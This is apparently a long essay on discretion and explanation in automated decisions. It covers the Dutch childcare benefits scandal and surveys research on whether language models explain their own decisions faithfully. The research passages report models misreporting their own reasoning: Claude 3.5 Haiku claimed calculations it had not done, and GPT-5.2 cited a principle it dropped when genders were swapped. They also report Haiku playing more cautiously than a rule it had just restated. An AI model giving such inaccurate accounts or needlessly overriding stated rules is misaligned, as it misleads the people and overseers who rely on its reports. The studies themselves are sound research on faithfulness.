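Automation changes who has discretion, but the debate about opacity treats humans and machines as rivals for the same job. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis traced how discretion shifted in two Dutch agencies, one that awarded student grants and one that collected traffic fines. At first, officials handled cases on paper and used their own judgement. Later, computers guided them through each case on a screen. Eventually the software decided nearly all cases without them, and most of the remaining staff built or managed the systems or dealt with the public.

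In their account, discretion moves to the people who design the system. These designers have to turn phrases in the law into fields and conditions, for instance by defining when a student counts as living away from home. Caseworkers used to decide that student by student, but a designer decides it for all students at once, usually without meeting any of them, and may not regard it as a policy decision.

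This kind of automation should, in principle, make individual decisions easier to explain, because software that applies fixed conditions can report exactly which one a student failed. When the condition itself does not suit the student, however, the person at the help desk can read it out but can't waive it, and the designer who wrote it will probably never hear about the case.

Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that a human official who meets a new situation that fits the rule poorly can reconsider what the rule means before deciding, while an algorithm can at best adjust afterwards, once somebody has corrected it. Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photographs, the company made an exception for them. Its moderators then had to decide whether a photograph still counted as breastfeeding if the baby wasn't eating, or if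 the child was much older. They argued about the reasons for the exception and adjusted the rule as they went. A trained image classifier applies the boundary it already has, sometimes with high confidence.

This affects explanations as well as decisions. A moderator who has just argued about a borderline photograph can say what made it borderline, but no equivalent explanation is available from a classifier that never detected anything unusual about it.

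Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote about classifiers in 2019, and their contrast fits AI agents less well. An agent told to prefer reliable tenants can consider an unusual application at length before it decides, and can write down why the case is difficult. This moves some discretion from the designer back to the individual case. But unless the deployer saves that reasoning and gives it to the agent in later cases, the agent may interpret the instruction differently for the next applicant. Whether the written reasoning determined the decision is also an open question.

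### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit scandal involved work pressure, a rigid rule and badly kept files. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros in benefit. Many spent years trying to find out what they had supposedly done.

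*Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives of the States General, 2020), the report of a Dutch parliamentary inquiry, found that a family could lose its benefit for a whole year because of a missing signature or a partly unpaid contribution. The law did not require this. In 2009 the government's own lawyer advised the tax office to judge each case on its merits. He thought the office could reduce the benefit instead of cancelling it, although he considered the stricter reading arguable. The office chose the stricter reading, and the highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019. The cabinet had earlier rejected a hardship clause, which would have let officials make exceptions, arguing that the benefits office should operate like a machine.

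The general policy sounded much kinder than the tax office's practice, and few examples of decoupling are as clear. In late 2013 a committee of ministers finished a letter to parliament that distinguished deliberate fraud from honest mistakes, called for proportionate action, and named trust as the starting point. The inquiry noted that the tax office's hard line was then "running at full steam" and that the committee had virtually no influence over it.

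What the office told individual families is best documented for one group of 232 parents, who all used the same childminding agency. For the National Ombudsman, van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder (2017), in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), reconstructed the correspondence. On 9 July 2014 the office entered into its system that all of these parents would lose their benefit from 1 September. It then sent them a series of letters:

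- On 15 July it told them that they would receive no more childcare benefit for 2014.
- On 21 July it invited them to submit evidence.
- On 21 August it formally confirmed that their entitlement ended after August.
- On 20 October it told them that they had no entitlement for any part of 2014.
- On 21 November it made that decision formal, and it demanded the money back.

The office thus asked for evidence only after it had decided. It told the Ombudsman that it did this to prevent parents from fabricating documents.

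The office told parents that they had not sufficiently proved that they had paid for all their hours of childcare, or that their documents were incomplete or incorrect. It did not say which documents or which months. This generic reason was particularly baffling for the many parents who had brought everything on the office's list. One clerk had looked through a couple's papers, noted that they seemed to be in order, and asked colleagues to phone if anything was missing. But the office gave none of the parents a second chance to add documents. Another mother repeatedly asked which of her documents were missing, and each time received the general list of required documents.

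The office had two difficulties in giving a better answer. First, it had stopped the payments without findings about most of these families. Inspectors had visited twenty childminders and examined the agency's books, and their doubts concerned the agency's administration and 20 to 30 individual files. No fact about the other parents' own cases had led to the decision, so the office had nothing specific to tell them. Second, the office had instructed staff, in the parents' files, to promise nothing and to say only that the assessment was continuing and might require more information. It later told the Ombudsman that this instruction concerned questions about new entitlements.

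The office argued that parents could eventually have used their own records to work out what was missing, though with difficulty. It conceded that it should have given better reasons. The parents filed 390 objections, and the office missed the legal deadline in 41 per cent of them, by an average of eighteen months. By November 2016 it had decided 344 of the objections and upheld 51 per cent of those. That is a high rate of error for decisions that the office had defended as careful, although parents with strong cases may have been more likely to object.

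The parents' lawyer had handled objections for about 45 of them. By comparing their files, she also noticed that the office sometimes decided identical cases differently. The office's stated reasons evidently did not bind its later decisions in the way Peters describes, and a single family could not have discovered this.

The office applied a second label, suspected malice or gross negligence, to some 25,000 to 35,000 people between 2012 and 2019, and refused them an affordable repayment plan. A later random check found the label unjustified in 94 per cent of cases by the standards of 2020, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had never told the parents the grounds. The office could therefore very rarely produce a sound, recorded reason that it had also given to the parent. Because the figure combines failures of evidence with failures of explanation,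 it doesn't establish how many of these parents had acted in good faith.

One possible cause appears in an internal memo from February 2016, which proposed clearing 7,000 requests for repayment plans by automatically applying the label to anyone who owed more than €3,000. The inquiry could not establish what happened to the proposal. When members of parliament asked about the label in May 2018, the government answered in general terms.

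People often call the affair an algorithmic scandal, which is partly right. The tax office used a self-learning model with several dozen indicators to select suspicious applications, and the Dutch data protection authority found its use of nationality discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that racial profiling was part of the system's design. But officials checked the selected applications by hand, and the suspicion about the 232 parents came from a team of fraud investigators. The vague letters and empty files came from people and the procedures they followed.

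### Parents who asked for their files

Parents eventually demanded their files. In November 2019 about 30 of them protested at the tax office in Rotterdam, and the first ten or so received their files the following month with large parts blacked out, according to NL Times' *Anger over blacked-out dossiers sent to tax office profiling victims* (2019). DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fraud scandal families are sent blacked-out files of ‘evidence’* (2019) reports the finance ministry's reply that the hidden passages concerned other people and the childcare organisations, and that the parents' own information was legible. The junior minister, Menno Snel, added that the document in one widely shared video was a report on a childcare institution with a single line about the family. If so, the document would have explained little about that family's case even unredacted.

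Snel had promised every parent a file within a month. In a Tweede Kamer debate on 4 March 2026, a member of parliament said that 2,304 days had passed since that promise (*Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt*, 2026). By then, reporters had obtained an internal memo from September 2025 about parents who asked whether they had carried the malice label, and why. The newspaper Trouw pointed out that the law entitles these parents to all the documents on this, but RTL Nieuws reported, based on the memo, that the benefits service did not simply hand them over. The government told the Tweede Kamer that the memo was an unfinished discussion paper and had led to no decision. It also said that parents receive a file with all the relevant documents and can ask the service to add to it.

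Lawyers dispute that. In Universiteit Leiden's *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again* (2026), the law professor Ymre Schuurmans says withholding the documents is unlawful because citizens need them to show a court why a decision was wrong. Dagblad010's *Gedupeerde ouders en ondernemers doen aangifte vanwege datakluis* (2026) reports that a lawyer for hundreds of parents and business owners filed a criminal complaint in August 2026 accusing officials of withholding or concealing evidence, after reports of a "data vault" with tens of millions of documents about the affair. It also reports that two junior ministers apologised for not telling parliament about the vault sooner.

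Social workers also took children of affected parents into care. DutchNews.nl counts more than 1,600 of them, and EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* (2026) puts the number in the thousands. About 300 of these children recently delivered a letter to parliament asking for an investigation into why the authorities had removed them from their homes. As of December 2026, they still did not know the exact reasons.

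## Can a language model say why it decided a particular case?

People often explain a decision by working out what would plausibly have influenced them. Language models learned to explain from text people wrote, so they may have picked up the same habit. Whether they can do better depends on how much their explanations draw on the computation that produced the decision.

### How a model decides and then explains

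A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it puts all the text so far through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the landlord's agent is about to write "accept" or "refuse". The landlord's instructions, the application and the credit report all feed into the calculation, which gives "refuse" the higher probability but doesn't produce a list of reasons.

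When the applicant asks why, the model repeats the procedure on a longer text that includes the refusal and her question. Some results of the earlier calculation are still available to it, so it could in principle report what drove the decision. But it could also write a convincing letter from the file alone, by picking the facts that usually count against a tenant. Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the letter will report what drove the decision. If the agent writes the letter days later from a saved file, the results of the earlier calculation are no longer available.

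Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they decide. The letter can then draw on that reasoning, but this helps only if the reasoning shaped the decision, and it may not have.

Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models, misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the model's computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and Anthropic summarises the result in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The model estimated the rough size of the sum while separately working out its last digit exactly, and combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1.

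Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them internally without such a guide. The schoolbook method justifies the answer, but it isn't how the model reached it. This does no harm with a sum, since both methods give 95. It could do harm when a model refuses a tenant, because the usual reasons for refusing someone might justify the decision but may rest on different facts from the actual reasons.

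Claude's account of its own work was sometimes accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, it wrote steps that matched what the researchers found inside it. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily work out, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead there. The missing trace is weaker evidence than the addition result, because the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. The researchers also needed a few hours to understand the computation behind a prompt of a few dozen words, so in 2025 they could not have checked the refusal of a tenant with a long file.

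### Explanations that help predict the next decision

Most research has compared models' explanations with their behavior without examining their internal workings. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a cue planted in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. Newer models are swayed by such cues less often, so these tests now detect fewer unfaithful explanations, even if the models' explanations are no more faithful in general.

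Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tried a different approach. If an explanation is faithful, someone who reads it should get better at guessing what the model will do in a similar case. They gave a model a description of, say, a heart patient, and it answered whether he had heart disease and explained why. A second model, the predictor, saw the description and the answer, along with another patient who differed in one or two respects. It guessed what the first model would say about this other patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

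*G* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and *A*₁ the share with it. A score of 1 means that the explanations made every guess correct, 0 means that they didn't help, and a negative score means that they made the guesses worse. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5 per cent of the time without explanations and 82.05 per cent with them, so

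*G* = (0.8205 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) = 0.0955 / 0.275 ≈ 0.347

Out of 1,000 guesses, the predictors initially got 275 wrong, and reading the explanations cut that by about 95, or roughly a third.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering medical diagnosis, employee turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent. The smallest models scored lowest, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not clearly better. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference.

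These gains are real but look smaller when the predictor is good. The two strongest of the five predictors were right about 78 and 79 per cent of the time without an explanation, and reading one added only about 5 percentage points. The gains also varied by subject, averaging 43 per cent on diabetes but only 6 per cent on moral dilemmas, where several open models' explanations made the guesses worse. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues measured this variation for two models, and it accounted for about a third of the shortfall in one and a seventh in the other.

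In 5.8 to 15.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was about 7 per cent for the frontier models. GPT-5.2, for example, had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that since the numbers were equal it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that carrying on would kill the women, GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

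GPT-5.2's principle of inaction does not explain its choice, because the model dropped the principle when a fact changed that the principle treats as irrelevant. Anyone who read only the first answer would have found it reasonable, since the principle is a respectable general rule and fits the choice. Each model answered each version only once, so chance could have played a part, but chance is less likely to explain why two models from different companies failed in the same way.

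The wider data offer little evidence that models hide their prejudices, though this example might suggest it. In the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the second person differed in education or occupation, and no more likely when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to put into words how they weigh the facts that matter most to the task. That suggests inability more than concealment, at least where the model has no obvious incentive to conceal anything.

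### How much of this is self-knowledge?

An explanation could help a predictor even if the model had no special knowledge of itself. Nisbett and Wilson found that people's reports of what had influenced them resembled outsiders' guesses, and the same might be true of models. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one written by a model from another company or family that had given the same answer. The predictors did slightly worse with these substitutes. The score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 family, and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Gemma 3, Google's family of open models.

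The model's own explanation did better in all five families, so models seem to have some access to their reasons. Part of the advantage may come from seeing their own chain of thought, but the Gemma models don't write one and had an advantage too. Still, the outsiders achieved around 90 per cent of the score. So a model's explanation helps mostly because it describes how a sensible decision-maker would weigh the facts, and the model had decided in roughly that way. These averages offer much less reassurance about decisions that were not sensible, which is when an applicant most needs an explanation.

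### Naming the facts that mattered most

A letter to a refused applicant usually names two or three facts as reasons. Researchers at the bank BNY ran counterfactual tests in *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) to see whether models correctly name the facts that influenced their decisions. Each model had to match 100 invented clients with one of 13 financial advisers, using 18 recorded facts about each client, such as age, financial goals and investible assets. For each match, it also had to list the three facts that had influenced it most.

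Pawar and colleagues then changed one fact to something very different and asked the model three more times. A fact's necessity score is the share of these reruns in which the recommendation changed. For its sufficiency score, they hid all the client's other facts and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same. They tested eight models and settings, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort.

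On either measure, about 58 per cent of the responses left out a fact that scored higher than the weakest of the three facts named. Models' rankings of their three facts correlated only weakly with the facts' scores, at about 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

The 58 per cent figure makes the models look worse than they are, because with fifteen unnamed facts, one can quite easily score higher than the weakest named fact, especially when each score rests on three reruns. In a second task, the models rated how risky a user's prompt was and named the features that made it risky. Each prompt had only three or four such features, so the models usually left at most one unnamed, and the rates fell to 26 per cent for necessity and 9 per cent for sufficiency.

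The models were much better at naming the facts that mattered overall. Across the whole adviser task, how often they named a fact correlated with its average necessity at about 0.90. They knew that goals, age and assets tend to drive these matches, but they were less reliable about which of them had driven a particular match. The two correlations are not strictly comparable, since one covers 18 averages and the other just three noisy scores at a time. (Whether models describe their general rules better than single cases needs a more direct test.)

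With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 was less likely to leave out a fact with a higher sufficiency score. It did so in 76 per cent of its adviser explanations when it didn't reason first, and in 40 per cent at high effort. More reasoning did not make it steadily better at putting the named facts in the right order.

These findings are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues, though they look worse. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. An incomplete explanation can still improve an observer's prediction. If the landlord's agent tells the applicant about her phone bill but leaves out her 14 months in the job, which counted for more, an observer still learns something true about the agent. But the applicant may spend a month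 disputing the bill and then be refused again.

Unsound explanations are common in smaller models. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), open models answered quiz questions by choosing among several short profiles, then said which profile they had ruled out and what it lacked. In about 32 per cent of the answers that named something specific, the profile did contain what the model said was missing.

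Where the complaint was accurate, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In one of three experiments, this changed the model's choice more than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did. In the other two, the difference was not reliable. Even an irrelevant sentence had more effect when added to the profile the model had ruled out than to one it hadn't mentioned. The stated reason was therefore better evidence of which rival the model was considering than of why it rejected that rival. These models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, are far weaker than the ones a bank would probably use, so the rates should not be applied to frontier models.

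### Agents that break a rule they have just restated

An agent that reasons in writing can also make a decision that doesn't follow from its reasoning. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) looked for this in agents playing Texas Hold'em poker, where a program can calculate what a simple betting rule requires. The agents were built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner.

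The agents almost always did what they had decided to do. When they had to write their decision on a labelled line before acting, their action contradicted it in only 0.7 per cent of cases for Haiku, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek and 1.8 per cent for Gemini. A cruder check, which searched the agents' free text for phrases such as "should raise", gave contradiction rates of 22 to 26 per cent for Haiku and Gemini. Most of these apparent contradictions were errors, because the search also matched moves the agents had considered and dropped. An auditor who searches an agent's notes for key phrases could make the same mistake.

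The agents were less reliable at reaching the right conclusion. In a further test, Haiku and DeepSeek had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the cost of staying in, as a share of the pot including that cost), the rule and their decision. Under the rule, they had to fold if their chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call (match the current bet). In one hand, Haiku put its chance at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so the rule required a raise. Haiku copied out the rule but called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

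Haiku broke the rule it had just restated in 218 of 1,928 decisions, or about 11 per cent. DeepSeek did so in about 3 per cent, and its mistakes came mostly from poor estimates. This failure depends a good deal on the model. In all but one of Haiku's violations, it played more cautiously than the rule required. If it had been bad at comparing numbers, it would have erred in both directions. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the rate of violations fell from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent.

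A tenant-screening agent with the same leaning could show decoupling within a single decision. It could restate a rule that accepts anyone with fewer than two missed bills, correctly note that the applicant has missed one, and still refuse her because her record is "not quite strong enough". Its letter could then contain a sensible policy and a specific reason, and she would notice that the policy entitled her to the flat only if she compared the two.

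Poker is very different from housing, and a broken rule here means only that an agent's decision contradicted the numbers and the rule it had written down. The results don't show that the thought about marginal strength caused Haiku to call. But they suggest a simple safeguard, which is to have the agent write its inputs, rule and decision on separate lines so that a program can check whether they agree.

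### True reasons that leave people refused

A deployer can avoid some of these problems by letting fixed rules decide and using the language model only to write the explanation. The actual reasons are then on record. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) studied this arrangement and found that an explanation can give a true reason and still be useless to the person who acts on it.

One test case was a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, correctly explained that the assets exceeded the $100,000 limit. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

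Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing what the person is asking for. When several reasons each suffice for a refusal, an explanation is recourse-valid exactly when it cites at least one changeable fact from each reason. In the family's case, the assets belong to one reason and the home to another, so an explanation that cites only the assets is not recourse-valid.

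Changing the fact that produced a decision usually changes the decision, but here it wouldn't, so a counterfactual test can mislead. An auditor who changed only the family's assets would see no effect and might conclude that the assets had nothing to do with the refusal. The necessity scores that Pawar and colleagues used could mislead in the same way wherever two facts would each have led to the same recommendation.

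Arunkumar collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models under seven sets of rules, which covered American food assistance, public housing and student aid, as well as permissions in software systems. In the main test, the models received the rules, the request and the decision. For refusals that could have several reasons, the five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave recourse-valid explanations 92 to 99 per cent of the time. The larger open models did so 44 to 97 per cent of the time, and the smaller ones 23 to 70 per cent. When a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the frontier average fell to 84 per cent.

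This is the most encouraging result for recent models, but the models were explaining decisions determined by somebody else's rules. The newest models that these studies tested on explaining their own decisions, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a much more mixed record. Access to the rules also matters a great deal. When Arunkumar withheld them from Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of the open models, its rate fell from 97 to 58 per cent overall and from 100 to 15 per cent on public housing. The letters will probably be worse if a deployer gives a model only the file and the outcome.

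Some of the failure is easy to fix. Adding one sentence that asked the model to name every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for each of the 14 open models that had been below 90 per cent. Asking the model what the person should change didn't help.

The measure is also generous because it gives credit if any change to the cited facts would work, even one the explanation never suggests. Arunkumar had 13 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, write directly to the person who made the request. Following the models' advice exactly as written reversed the refusal in 8 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

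Reviewers can miss unhelpful explanations if they check only whether the reasons given are correct. Arunkumar had three models rate explanations on that basis, and they gave 84 to 89 per cent a high mark, largely regardless of whether the explanations would help anyone. When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna told good explanations from bad ones almost perfectly.

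### Do some groups get worse explanations?

Models that explain well on average could still explain badly to particular groups of people. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave five models 80 pairs of scenarios from hiring, medical triage, credit and law. The scenarios in each pair differed only in a name or a similar sign of the person's sex, race, age or religion. Each scenario stated the decision, and the model only had to justify it. Veldanda reports that the two justifications differed by 30 words on average, as well as in tone, hedging and reading level, and that all of these differences were statistically significant.

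That is poor evidence of bias. Veldanda measured the size of each difference regardless of its direction, and any two pieces of writing differ a little, so the average was bound to be above zero. The study did not include pairs of names from the same group, which would have shown how much variation to expect anyway.

The differences between groups are small and mixed when direction is taken into account. Explanations for women were about 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for racial minorities were 2 words shorter than those for white people, which could easily be due to chance. Explanations for Muslims contained fewer distinct points than those for Christians, but that comparison covers only eight scenarios. One model, Qwen3 32B, occasionally wrote fewer than ten words for one name and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda's measure of faithfulness compares a model's justification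 of a decision with its justification of the opposite decision, so it can't show whether either one is faithful.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had a stronger design in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, because they could check each explanation against an answer key. A conventional scoring model made the decisions, and the explanation tool SHAP identified the three facts that had counted most in each. Five language models then used this information to write letters to 400 people whom the scoring model had assessed unfavourably for credit, promotion or education. Each model wrote its letters with the person's sex, race or other protected characteristic included, then left out, then swapped for another.

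The better models described the decisions accurately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated whether a fact had counted for or against the person 98.6 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 did so 94.4 per cent of the time, and neither showed a gap in accuracy between groups. All 19 gaps that Van den Bulck and colleagues found came from the other three models.

The clearest case involved GPT-4o mini, which correctly identified whether a fact had helped or hurt only 71 per cent of the time. In one dataset, having one to five years of work experience had counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini treated longer experience as better, and in 37 of 39 letters it gave these years as a reason for the refusal. More women than men had this amount of experience, so the letters got the effect of the most important fact right for 37 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men. The gap could arise without any prejudice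 about women, because the model relied on a plausible assumption about experience instead of the figures it was given, and this error affected mostly women.

In letters about law school admission, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often added that the applicant's race and gender had played no part in the decision. It did so in 38 per cent of letters to non-white applicants and 12 per cent of letters to white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate dropped to 10 per cent. The assurance was true, but it used up space in letters limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 per cent of the less important facts in the file when the researchers included race, and 28.0 per cent when they left it out. A general statement about the system's fairness had displaced detail about the person's own case, though nobody had told the model to be evasive.

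Leaving out protected characteristics almost eliminated these assurances, but it did not correct GPT-4o mini's errors about work experience. In the employment dataset, it also led GPT-4o mini to more often replace a fact in an employee's file with the value most common among successful employees, and then base its explanation on the invented value. The share of stated facts that were correct in letters to women fell from 95.6 per cent with sex and the other protected characteristics included to 84.2 per cent without them.

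## Do models describe their general rules more accurately than single cases?

If inability causes the predicted pattern, an agent must describe its rule more accurately than it explains its decisions, not just more convincingly. If the landlord's agent says it weighs income twice as heavily as payment history, its decisions on hundreds of applications should fit that description, just as its reason for one refusal should pass a counterfactual test. Researchers can check the general claim by comparing the agent's stated policy, the rule it says it follows, with its fitted policy, the rule they estimate statistically from its decisions.

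### Models that learned a rule from examples

A model can sometimes describe its rule correctly by guessing. Most people prefer a quiet flat to a noisy one, so a model that claims to value quiet will often be right without knowing anything about itself. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ruled this out by giving models random preferences. They took 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat and Thor choosing a fridge, and gave each one five random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights.

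A regression on the models' new choices confirmed that they had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models, which could not look back at those choices, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense cannot explain the result. Still, a correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights.

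After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the models' reports for the other half became much more accurate, with correlations rising to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also got better at describing preferences that nobody had trained into them, with GPT-4o improving from 0.46 to 0.71. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80.

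This kind of training can also change the rule a model follows. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which argues that models' descriptions of themselves are generic, found that models could learn to predict their own behaviour, but that the training also changed that behaviour. A deployer who trains an agent to describe its policy would therefore have to estimate the policy again after the training.

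Plunkett and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on simpler tendencies, in which Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse choices and found that the models could then say which tendency they had acquired. One described its attitude to lotteries as "Risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). A follow-up, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), found that a very small change to a model can produce this ability, but that the internal representations behind it are specific to one domain. A model that correctly describes its attitude to lotteries may therefore be wrong about how it screens tenants.

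None of this requires a model to observe itself at work. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught it, as a side effect, to describe Macbeth as liking low ceilings. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) review the evidence for introspection sceptically and note that such reports may reflect stored self-knowledge instead of real-time monitoring. Stored knowledge is good enough for a landlord who wants to know the agent's rule, but it is less help to a refused applicant, because she can know that payment history usually counts heavily without knowing what happened when the agent read her file.

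A model can also follow a rule long before it can state it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models. Models of every size learned to make the right choices, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. Partway through one training run, that model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. With three times as much training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers had never trained it to report anything. Two of the smaller models' final reports tended to contradict their choices.

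Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can describe a preference only if the preference is stored in an early enough layer for the model's existing language machinery to use. In support of this, they found that a 14-billion-parameter model described its preferences much more accurately when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Consistent decisions therefore do not guarantee that a deployed agent can describe the rule behind them.

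These experiments also made the task fairly easy, because every rule was a weighted sum of five attributes that the question listed. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to put rules into its own words. It received 20 sets of labelled points on a plane, predicted the labels of new points, and stated the rule it had used. Its predictions matched the pattern in the data in six sets and largely matched it in four more. The stated rule also matched in the first six, but in the other four it was plausible and wrong. In the remaining ten sets, neither the predictions nor the rule matched.

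### Principles that give way in concrete cases

People often endorse a principle and then abandon it in a particular case. Economists therefore distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones, which they infer from choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for the same gap in language models, using 23 general questions and a set of concrete scenarios for each. GPT-4.1, for example, agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to spare five pedestrians. When swerving meant hitting two people, it chose to let the car hit the five, explaining that the two would not otherwise have been at risk.

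To measure the gap, Gu and colleagues asked each general question in ten wordings and recorded how often the model endorsed a principle. They compared this with how often its choices in the scenarios followed the principle:

*D* = |Pr(principle | scenario) − Pr(principle)|

If a model endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in six of ten scenarios, *D* is 0.3. *D* averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

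Some of these contradictions are weaker than they look. Someone who would sacrifice one person for five has not agreed to sacrifice two, and the researchers supplied the broader principle. In another example, GPT-4.1 said that people put looks before money when choosing a partner, then picked the better-looking partner as Peter and the richer one as Kate. But its first answer described how people choose, not how the model itself would. Its explanation of Kate's choice is more troubling, because it cited compatibility and stability and left out gender, the only thing the researchers had changed. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) adds that the models faced no consequences from their choices, so even the "revealed" preferences were hypothetical.

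The size of the gap also depends heavily on whether models are allowed to decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from asking the models which values should take priority in general, and the other came from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to pick a side every time, the match between the rankings varied widely between models. The match improved when models could answer the general questions with "equal" or "it depends" and the researchers dropped those answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Part of the apparent gap had come from forcing models to rank values when they had no firm preference between them.

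When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because some models then rarely chose a side and left few choices to rank. That condition is a poor guide to tenant screening, where the agent has to accept or refuse. Tenant screening is more like the condition in which models could answer freely about principles but had to choose in specific cases. In that condition, some models' stated priorities matched their choices fairly well.

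Neither study found models especially willing to state their principles. Gu and colleagues left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84 per cent of the general questions, although it did make choices in concrete scenarios. This is the opposite of an agent that defends its policy eloquently but becomes vague about a particular case. But the general questions were about contested moral values, and a company may train its model to stay neutral on those while leaving it free to praise a landlord's screening policy.

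### Estimating the rule an agent follows

Loan decisions are very different from moral dilemmas. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used past decisions by the European Court of Human Rights and by German credit officers to test whether language models weigh the facts as the court and the officers did.

They begin by turning each case into a row of numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, one for each recorded fact. The fitted policy is the set of weights β that best predicts the decisions in the equation

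log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + …

where *p* is the probability of one of the two outcomes, say acceptance. A large positive β means that the fact counts strongly towards acceptance. Weller and Barkett use a version called ridge regression, which penalises large weights so that a few odd cases cannot produce extreme estimates. The calculation needs only the facts and the outcomes, and ignores whatever the decision-maker says about its reasons.

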